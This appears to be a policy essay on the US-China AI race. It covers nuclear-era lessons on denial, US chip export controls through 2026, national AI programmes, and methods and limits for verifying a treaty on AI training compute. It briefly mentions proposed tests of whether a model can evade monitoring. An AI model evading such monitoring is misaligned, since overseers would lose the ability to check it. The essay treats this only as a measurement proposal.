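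Better evidence would come from how officials compare their options in private. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build. An American or Chinese assessment that left out the same option would suggest that officials had assumed a race without checking whether they wanted one. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes the other side more likely to race, so assuming a race could bring one about.

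Outsiders are unlikely to see those documents soon, but they could see how each government answers a specific offer. A willingness to talk would be weak evidence that a government wants restraint, since one that planned to cheat would also welcome an agreement that bound its rival. A government would give stronger evidence by accepting terms that would hurt it only if it cheated, such as early inspections or the automatic loss of chips for breaking the limit. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a government might want restraint and still fear that inspectors would steal its secrets.

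## Why governments start their own programmes, and what denial does

American policy towards China has so far relied more on denial than on offers. Denial means slowing a rival by withholding what it needs. Supporters expect a country with fewer chips to build weaker models, while critics expect it to learn to make its own chips, which other countries could not then withhold. Governments tried the same policy on nuclear weapons decades earlier, and the outcomes of those cases are known.

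### Security, politics at home and status

The political scientist Scott Sagan set out three explanations for nuclear programmes in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). In the security model, a government builds a bomb because it faces a rival that has one or may soon get one, and does not trust an ally to protect it. In the domestic politics model, a programme grows because it benefits particular people, such as scientists who want large laboratories or politicians who want votes. In the norms model, a government wants the bomb for what it represents. Sagan compares nuclear weapons to flags, airlines and Olympic teams, which governments think a modern state ought to have.

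The effect of denial should depend on the motive behind the programme. A government that builds out of fear still has that reason after losing foreign help, and may be more afraid. A project that depends on a few officials may collapse if they cannot get equipment, unless they use the refusal to argue for a bigger budget. A government that wants status may take the refusal as an insult and value a domestic version more.

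| Country | What set it off | What others withheld | Time to the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Bomb designs and uranium | 4 years |
| Britain | End of American cooperation under the McMahon Act of 1946 | Designs, data and materials | 5 years 9 months from the decision of January 1947 |
| China | American nuclear threats in the 1950s | A sample Soviet bomb from June 1959, and Soviet engineers from 1960 | 5 years 4 months from June 1959 |
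| India | China's test, October 1964 | A promise of nuclear protection | 9 years 7 months |

The Soviet Union fits the security model best. It had run a small research programme since 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee to run the work under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and gave it priority for the country's resources. The United States had kept its project secret from its Soviet ally and, with Britain, had tried to buy up the world's known uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought a Soviet bomb could be twenty years away.

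The Soviet Union took only four years to build an atomic bomb because its spies had obtained the design of the Nagasaki bomb and its troops had found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany. Soviet scientists estimated that the uranium saved them about a year. The shortage of uranium had therefore been a real obstacle, and Groves was wrong mainly about how long the Soviet Union would take to find more.

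British scientists had helped build the American bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue working together after the war. But Congress then passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. In January 1947, six British ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Status mattered to at least one of them, the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. A few months earlier, after his American counterpart had talked down to him, he had told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

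Britain wanted a bomb before the act passed, since its government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945. The act forced Britain to repeat work its own scientists had already helped to do. In 1957 Britain showed that it could manage without American help by testing its first hydrogen bomb. The United States changed the law the next year, and cooperation resumed.

Mao Zedong approved China's programme in January 1955, after American officials had hinted at nuclear attacks during the Korean War and a crisis over Taiwan. The Soviet Union promised a sample bomb in 1957, withdrew the promise in June 1959 and called its engineers home the next year. By then they had designed and largely equipped the plant that would enrich China's uranium. China named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the refusal. The refusal probably delayed the first test, but it left Moscow with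 no control over the weapon.

India is the hardest case for the security model. It lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. India asked the nuclear powers for protection and got no firm guarantee, but it did not rush to build its own bomb. The government approved preparatory work, and ten years passed before Indira Gandhi ordered a test, in May 1974, during a wave of strikes. Her popularity rose afterwards. Sagan thinks domestic politics explains this timing better than fear of China.

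Other countries had also withheld little of the technology. The plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied. After the test, exporters tightened their rules, and India did not test again for 24 years, though Indian politics and American pressure also contributed to the delay.

The Soviet, British and Chinese governments all wanted a bomb before anyone refused to help them, so these cases do not support the strongest form of the critics' argument, that denial creates rivals. But denial did turn Britain and China from partners into independent builders, and the countries that had refused to help lost influence over what the two built.

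The cases also make denial look weaker than it is, because all four countries succeeded. A fair test would include countries that wanted a bomb and never got one. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig found in a wider sample that states that received sensitive nuclear help were more likely to acquire weapons. Jacques Hymans showed in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that all seven countries that started serious programmes before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. Export rules became much stricter in the 1970s, so denial may explain the later failures and delays, but Hymans mostly blames leaders who interfered with their own scientists.

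The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because the goal of a bomb programme does not change. Britain's 1952 bomb could destroy a city even though the Americans had built theirs seven years earlier, so denial had only delayed Britain. AI keeps improving, and a country five years behind in chips might still be several years behind when it makes the chip it first set out to copy. Denial is therefore more useful against an AI programme, provided that the follower cannot steal or copy the finished model. The comparison fits better on motives, since a state that has lost access to a foreign technology has good reason to fear losing it again.

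### What Washington has withheld since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China AI chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with each other. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did most AI calculations as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data more slowly. A second rule covered both chips in October 2023. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

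The policy has not tightened steadily since then:

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of closed models | Tighter |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
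| July 2025 | The administration agreed to allow H20 sales again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Officials began considering H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too | Tighter |
| November 2026 | A new rule covered chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes the first of these, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office. The change of January 2026 mattered more to China. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse any application to sell the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists new conditions, including enough supply for American buyers and independent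 testing in the United States. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the seller must show that the computing power it exports will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

The guidance in May addressed an uncertainty left by the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) dates the licence requirement to November 2023.

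### Renting and smuggling

A Chinese company can train a model by renting chips in a foreign data centre and using them over the internet. For years American rules covered the shipping of chips but not this kind of use. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to close this gap without treating the rental itself as an export. Sellers need a licence to supply chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries.

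Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. At full speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips to train a modest model, but training a frontier model on them would take too long for it to compete.

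The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A company could stay below it by spreading its work over unconnected sites, but the slow links between them would make training one large model much harder. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's statements about the legality of those arrangements can be disputed.

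The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American parents are exempt in these countries. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from "countries of concern" using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

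Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling seriously undermined the export controls or barely mattered.

The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The timeline in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed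 the following month. The new rule came almost a year and a half later.

Diplomacy explains part of the delay, because a government that also wants a trade truce will sometimes choose not to enforce its own controls. Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though the bureau is part of the Commerce Department.

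### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

China has ended up with few of Nvidia's H200 chips even though its companies want them. By early November about 600,000 were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval to import them in bulk, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is almost as many AI chips as Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of the year. Most of them probably reached Hong Kong after mid-July, when an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived there or on the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

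Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that the US allowed each company to buy up to 100,000, but ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 by August. Chinese officials wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, to leave room for domestic chipmakers. In July, officials had told companies to give priority to Chinese chips for running models, while allowing them to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

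Demand for Nvidia's products is still strong among Chinese companies. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington does not allow China to buy, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered over 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules permit, worth more than $35 billion at list price.

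In 2026, it was mainly Beijing that kept this chip from Chinese companies. Its policy works like a tariff that protects a young industry. Chinese AI companies pay more for computing power, or do without it, so that Huawei and others have customers. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within a year or two would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in a warehouse. Beijing's choice suggests that it fears dependence more than a short delay, which fits the view that it expects a long contest.

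### Whether the controls slow China down

Those prices support the view that the controls work. According to the same report, Chinese laboratories prefer the H200 to domestic chips for training because domestic chips cannot yet match it. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) also distinguishes training from overall chip share. The American advantage in total computing power, which Parrack puts at nine to one, would surely be smaller if Chinese companies could buy all the chips they could afford.

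The controls have not done comparable damage to Nvidia. Its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This weakens the argument that American chipmakers need Chinese customers to pay for their research.

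Critics of the controls say that Chinese suppliers have filled the gap left by Nvidia. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives estimates from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers in the count grew. According to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, who has an interest in blaming the controls, has said that the company had about 95% of the market before they were introduced.

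A rough calculation from IDC's numbers suggests that Chinese companies may have replaced most of the chip sales Nvidia lost. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by up to 270,000, which would replace up to about half of that. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, shipped roughly 140,000 in all and Cambricon 100,000, and some of those were also new sales. Chinese companies replaced less of the computing power, because their chips are generally weaker. The estimate Anthropic cites, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia worldwide in 2026, is a better guide to the remaining gap.

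It is harder to say how much of this growth the controls caused. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and in 2017 it announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Both plans came years before the controls, as did YMTC's effort to replace American machines. Like Britain and China in the nuclear cases, the Chinese chip industry already had the ambition. But it lacked customers, because a Chinese AI laboratory in 2021 had little reason to buy a worse chip from Huawei. The American controls gave laboratories a reason in 2022, and Beijing's import limits have since reinforced it.

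Both sides can be right about different periods. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power each year and make 10 at home, with home production growing by 20% a year. Controls cut imports to 20 but make home production grow by 80% a year. After t years, its annual supply is

100 + 10 × 1.2ᵗ without controls, and 20 + 10 × 1.8ᵗ with them.

In an example with invented numbers, controls initially cut China's supply of computing power from 110 to 30. Three years later, supply is still about a third lower than it would be without them. In the fourth year, China gets slightly more with controls than without them, 125 against 121, and by the sixth it has also accumulated more computing power in total. The conclusion depends on this pattern of early loss and later gain, not on the exact numbers. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI to arrive within three years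 therefore has more reason to favour the controls than someone who expects a contest lasting a decade.

The crossover depends mostly on how fast China's own chip production can grow, which depends on chipmaking machines. If production grew by 40% a year instead of 80%, China would not pull ahead until the eighth year. Withholding chips gives Chinese chipmakers a market, but they are less able to serve it if they can't buy foreign chipmaking equipment. ASML has never been able to sell China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret Chinese project had built a prototype of such a machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

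This makes the equipment controls the stronger part of the American policy. The case for withholding chips is more mixed. Selling more H200s would help Chinese laboratories train better models now, but it would also take customers from Huawei. That is presumably why Beijing is keeping the chips out, and as long as it does, the United States cannot use chip sales to slow China's chipmakers.

Each year that China makes more of its own chips, lifting the controls becomes a weaker offer in talks on restraint. An agreement that relied on foreign suppliers to cut off a country that broke it would also become harder to enforce. If Washington intends to trade the controls for a limit on AI, it will get a better deal by doing so early.

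### The countries in between

Governments that neither lead the race nor face American controls as severe as China's have also started programmes. The European Commission's began in February 2025 as a €20 billion plan for up to five AI "gigafactories", computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. By November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was describing seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion. Anthropic alone would spend somewhat more than that on computing in a year at its current rate.

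| Programme | Money or scale | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| EU | About €30 billion for seven gigafactories | Computing power in Europe, enough to train very large models |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, approved in 2024 | Cheap shared chips, and models for Indian languages |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won (some $380 million) for a model competition begun in 2025 | Home-built models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best |
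| Japan | ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI up to 2030, announced in 2024 | A domestic chip industry, and models for robots and factories |
| United Arab Emirates | A campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 gigawatts, announced in 2025 | Hosting other countries' AI, alongside its own Falcon models |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a company its sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025 | Selling computing power, and models in Arabic |
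| Britain | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, and 20 times more public computing power by 2030 | Backing British companies and researchers |

South Korea comes closest to seeking a frontier model. In August 2025 its government chose five teams, lent them chips and planned to eliminate teams until two remained. The government wants independence as well as quality, and in January 2026 it dropped the entry from Naver, the country's largest internet company, which had used part of a Chinese model. But the programme aims for only 95% of the best models' performance, and its $380 million budget is roughly what one leading system can cost.

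The EU wants to be able to train a frontier model, though its gigafactories come without a developer to train one. The Emirates mainly want to own the data centres where frontier models run. India, Japan and Britain mainly want independence, or at least some protection against being cut off. An Indian hospital or a Japanese factory can do a great deal with a model a year or two behind the best, as long as nobody abroad can switch it off.

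None of these programmes offers complete independence, because nearly all of them use Nvidia's chips. A government that replaces an American model with its own still depends on American hardware, which Washington has more experience using as leverage. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates needed American permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Japan is a partial exception, since much of its money goes to Rapidus, a company that hopes to make advanced chips in Japan.

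Sagan's other two motives are easy to find here. Britain's plan said the country should be an AI "maker" and not just a "taker", and South Korea's president promised to make it one of the world's top three AI powers. Subsidies also please domestic companies. Nvidia, which has spent years telling governments that every country needs its own AI, gains too. In August 2025 it expected to earn over $20 billion from such programmes in a single year.

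A government with modest aims can still build a large amount of computing capacity. One gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 could reach the compute ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about three hours. An agreement that covered only the United States and China would therefore leave other governments with facilities that could be used to exceed that ceiling, whatever their original purpose.

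### Whether switching off Anthropic's models added to demand

In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for everyone, so customers in allied countries lost access along with those in hostile ones. This was the clearest example yet of the risk that national programmes are supposed to insure against. It cannot have prompted the programmes in the table, because all of them were already under way.

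On the whole, earlier American restrictions did not prompt governments to start their own programmes. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 close partners buy chips freely while limiting most other countries, including India, the Gulf states and 17 of the EU's 27 members. If fear of denial were the main motive, the favoured countries should have been less interested in programmes of their own. But South Korea, Japan and Britain were among the 18 and went ahead anyway. A mixture of industrial policy and pride seems to explain their programmes at least as well as fear of denial does.

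The June order may have made existing programmes larger. The European plan has grown since 2025, but companies and governments had already offered 60 possible sites by June 2025, so there was pressure to expand it a year before the order. Separating the two causes would require budget papers or ministers' accounts that cite the order as a reason.

Denying access is more likely to affect what governments ask for. A new national model takes years to build and would still be weaker than the one Washington withdrew. A ministry that wants protection next month can download an open-weight model, and the best of those are Chinese. Washington could reduce demand for both national and Chinese models by promising its allies notice before it withdraws a model again, or continued access for hospitals and other essential users. Washington took twelve years to relax the McMahon Act's limits on sharing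 nuclear information, and Britain had built its own bomb by then.

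## Whether a promise to stop or slow can be checked

Export controls work without the rival's consent, but a mutual pause or slowdown depends on each side keeping its word. Critics say China would sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons, and Chinese officials have similar reasons to suspect Washington. Verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, and how well it could work for AI depends on what they promise. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check than a limit on research, because a large run occupies thousands of chips for months, while a better training method can start as an idea in one researcher's head.

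*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country has described its declared computing accurately, and that it has declared everything. The second task involves accounting for all the work in known data centres and looking for unknown ones. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so perfect records from every known data centre would give little assurance if nobody could rule out a secret one.

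### Counting chips

Most proposals start with chips because, unlike software, they are hard to copy. A registry would record each advanced chip when it left the factory and whenever it changed owners. Governments could start one for new chips fairly soon because few companies make them. Existing chips would be harder to register. Nvidia and TSMC have customer records, but those records give the wrong location for smuggled chips.

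Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections. They would not rely on governments to hand over their chips for monitoring, since each government would assume that the other was holding some back.

A chip's location could also be checked remotely. Computers at known places would send the chip a message, and it would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The faster the reply, the closer the chip must be, though this gives only a rough location. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place, and owners of older chips might refuse to install the necessary software. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that renting chips in a different country is another way around such checks.

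### Seeing what the chips are doing

Satellites can already spot the largest data centres, but their images do not show what the chips inside are doing, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement. A chip that has trained a forbidden model carries no trace comparable to the uranium a nuclear inspector can find by swabbing a wall.

To check a promise to stop or slow training, inspectors would need records. A developer can save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, together with the data and code that turned each copy into the next. Inspectors would choose a few of these intervals at random, repeat the calculations on chips they trusted and check that the results matched. Power meters would show whether the data centre had used more electricity than the declared work required. If it had, the chips had probably done other work as well.

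Baker and colleagues describe two other sources of evidence. Devices on the cables between chips could record the data passing through, and engineers could fit some versions to existing data centres. Chips could also keep secure logs of their own work. These logs would give the most detail, but a government would have to trust chips that its rival might have designed or tampered with.

Hostile governments cannot yet rely on any of this equipment. The UN board reports that expert estimates for checks built into hardware range from feasible within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to impossible. The work is still at an early stage, with the think tank IFP recommending that an American consortium set up test equipment and build a fully verifiable data centre.

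*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new verification tools it surveys would let the data centres reopen. A complete shutdown is easier to check than a slowdown, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are off, but it would cost far more.

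### Asking the people who know

Research on a few chips uses too little power for satellites or electricity companies to detect, so inspectors would have to learn about it from people. Whistleblower programmes could offer asylum to anyone who reported a violation, and a way to report it despite heavy state surveillance. Inspectors could also interview researchers in neutral places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that both of these measures could start within a year. It estimates one to four years for AI systems that would examine secret data and report only a conclusion.

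Secrets become harder to keep as more people share them. If each of n people independently has a probability q of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each person on a secret project independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the project has about a 40% chance of exposure with 50 staff and 87% with 200. But a government would choose loyal people and could threaten their families. If that cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of exposure with 200 staff would fall to 18%. A laboratory that handed more of its research to AI would also need fewer staff, so fewer people could expose it.

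Evaluators have already started work inside Anthropic, according to Amodei. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes what the company wants them to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

Dean and Larsen propose giving an auditor a log of every job on every chip, showing who started it and what data and code it used. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. They think a company under pressure could get round the basic version, for example by using outside chips or by labelling work on more capable models as something else. With extra checks, they expect to limit the error to about 6%.

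### Hiding some of the chips

Suppose a country has chips equivalent to one million of Nvidia's H100s and keeps some of them secret. The number is invented but plausible, since Nvidia and Huawei ship more AI chips than that in China in half a year, though many are slower than an H100. The size of a secret training run, in operations, is

number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed used × time.

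An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format. If the run uses half that speed, each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8 × 10²¹ in 90 days. The table shows how many chips the country must hide for runs of different sizes.

| Size of the secret run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
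| 10²⁴ operations | 130 (0.013% of the million) | 32 (0.003%) |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1,300 (0.13%) | 320 (0.03%) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 13,000 (1.3%) | 3,200 (0.3%) |
| 10²⁷ operations | 130,000 (13%) | 32,000 (3.2%) |

A less efficient run, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed, would need two and a half times as many chips.

*AI 2040*, released by forecasters at the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a deal between the United States and China called Plan A. Each country would move its chips to data centres that the other could inspect and publish all its AI research, and the two would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together. The forecasters estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text.

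The missing 1.5% of a million chips is 15,000, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 77 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 20 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, so satellites might well miss them. The country could also scatter them in groups small enough to escape the draft treaty's rules, but it would then need more than 900 sites, plus people to look after them.

Alexander reports that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is compatible with the table, because one training run would not be enough to win the race. The secret laboratory would also need chips for experiments, and the supervised projects would keep improving with about 66 times as much computing power. The same 15,000 chips would be more dangerous under a treaty that froze everyone else. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the forecasters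 behind these figures had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

Scher and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. If the country's stock grew to ten million chips, the same 1.5% would be 150,000, enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations in 77 days.

Measurement errors at known data centres could matter more than secret sites. Dean and Larsen hope to achieve an error of 6%, which would leave 60,000 of the million chips unaccounted for, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three weeks. That error is small enough to check whether a company has cut its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%, but far too large to check a ban on every run above a threshold.

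### What better algorithms do to a compute limit

Figures that Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 make such a promise harder to check. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶, if nobody limited the speed of its research.

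State laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to help decide which models count as frontier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that this threshold could miss quite capable models. He said that relying on it alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Plan A would publish all AI research on the assumption that inspectors were watching every group of chips large enough to use it. If about 13,000 hidden chips can train a frontier model, publication would give a secret laboratory the algorithms it needs as well.

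Another user, Vladimir Nesov, points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶. Nesov guesses that some of Anthropic's smaller Opus models took about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute. If so, the cheating country in the example would have to hide 2.5% of its chips to train one, slightly more than Plan A expects a country to manage.

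That number would not stay at 25,000 for long. If the computation a run needs falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run that needs 13,000 chips today would need about 1,400 in two years. The fall may also have sped up. An analysis by METR, which tests frontier models, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, according to 机器之心. Improvement in scores on a broad set of tests has not sped up as much.

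### Lower thresholds, less research or fewer chips

Anthropic has responded by proposing, since June, a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for rules on large developers. McCandlish thinks this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient. But a tenfold cut offsets only about two years of progress at a factor of three a year, and inspectors would have to look for groups of chips a tenth of the size.

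The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of Kaplan's figure. As the table shows, 130 hidden chips could exceed it within 90 days. Such a run would violate the treaty without producing anything close to today's best models. The low ceiling therefore gives inspectors some time before a violation becomes dangerous, though each improvement in algorithms shortens that time.

Governments could also limit research, as the draft treaty would. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, as much as two years of ordinary progress would.

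A ban on new model designs would not be enough. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. A research limit would therefore have to cover how people collect and filter text, which many businesses do for harmless reasons. Their largest experiment used 10¹⁹ operations. One H100 chip could do that in about three hours, so nobody monitoring data centres would notice it.

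However, small experiments may not reveal which ideas work in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. A laboratory that could not do large runs might discard the design. A limit on compute would therefore slow some research too, although Davidson doubts that this effect would greatly slow AI systems that were improving their own algorithms.

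A limit on the total number of chips would slow research more directly than a limit on single training runs. Developers need compute for experiments and for producing training data as well as for the final run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Inspectors would also find it easier to count chips than to work out what each one had done. Kaplan's figures therefore probably weaken the case for a limit on total chips less than the case for a limit on single runs. But a limit on total chips would restrict harmless uses of AI, and a hidden stock of chips would give a cheat a greater advantage if everyone else had fewer.

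Kaplan would measure what models can do instead of relying on compute. His proposal combines pretraining loss with test scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research that AI performs. Loss alone is not enough. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902), which suggests a stronger model, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability and o3 scored 149. A limit on loss alone would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse with little harm to their business, because customers do not pay for low loss. Test scores are harder to fake without making the product worse, but they help only with models that a developer shows to inspectors.

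### What an inspector could steal or strike

Governments may refuse effective inspections because inspectors who can detect violations can also spy. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and Daley thinks each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

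Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival can also show it where to attack. This problem is serious for AI because an inspector could carry off a model's weights on a few storage drives, and an accurate list of a country's data centres and their power supplies would greatly help a rival plan sabotage.

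Secrecy limits outside checks even when the company and the evaluator are both American. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which an American regulator might do but a Chinese official has little reason to do.

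Some technical methods reveal less about the systems being checked. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on a secret model and a secret test and see only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand everything a state could try. The board also suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and guard together. Power meters are less intrusive because they cannot read a model, but this also means they cannot show what the chips are computing.

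Daley warns that tools that find more signs of cheating in a government's records will also find more of its secrets. A government that realised this might hand over fewer records, which would leave its rival less certain than before.

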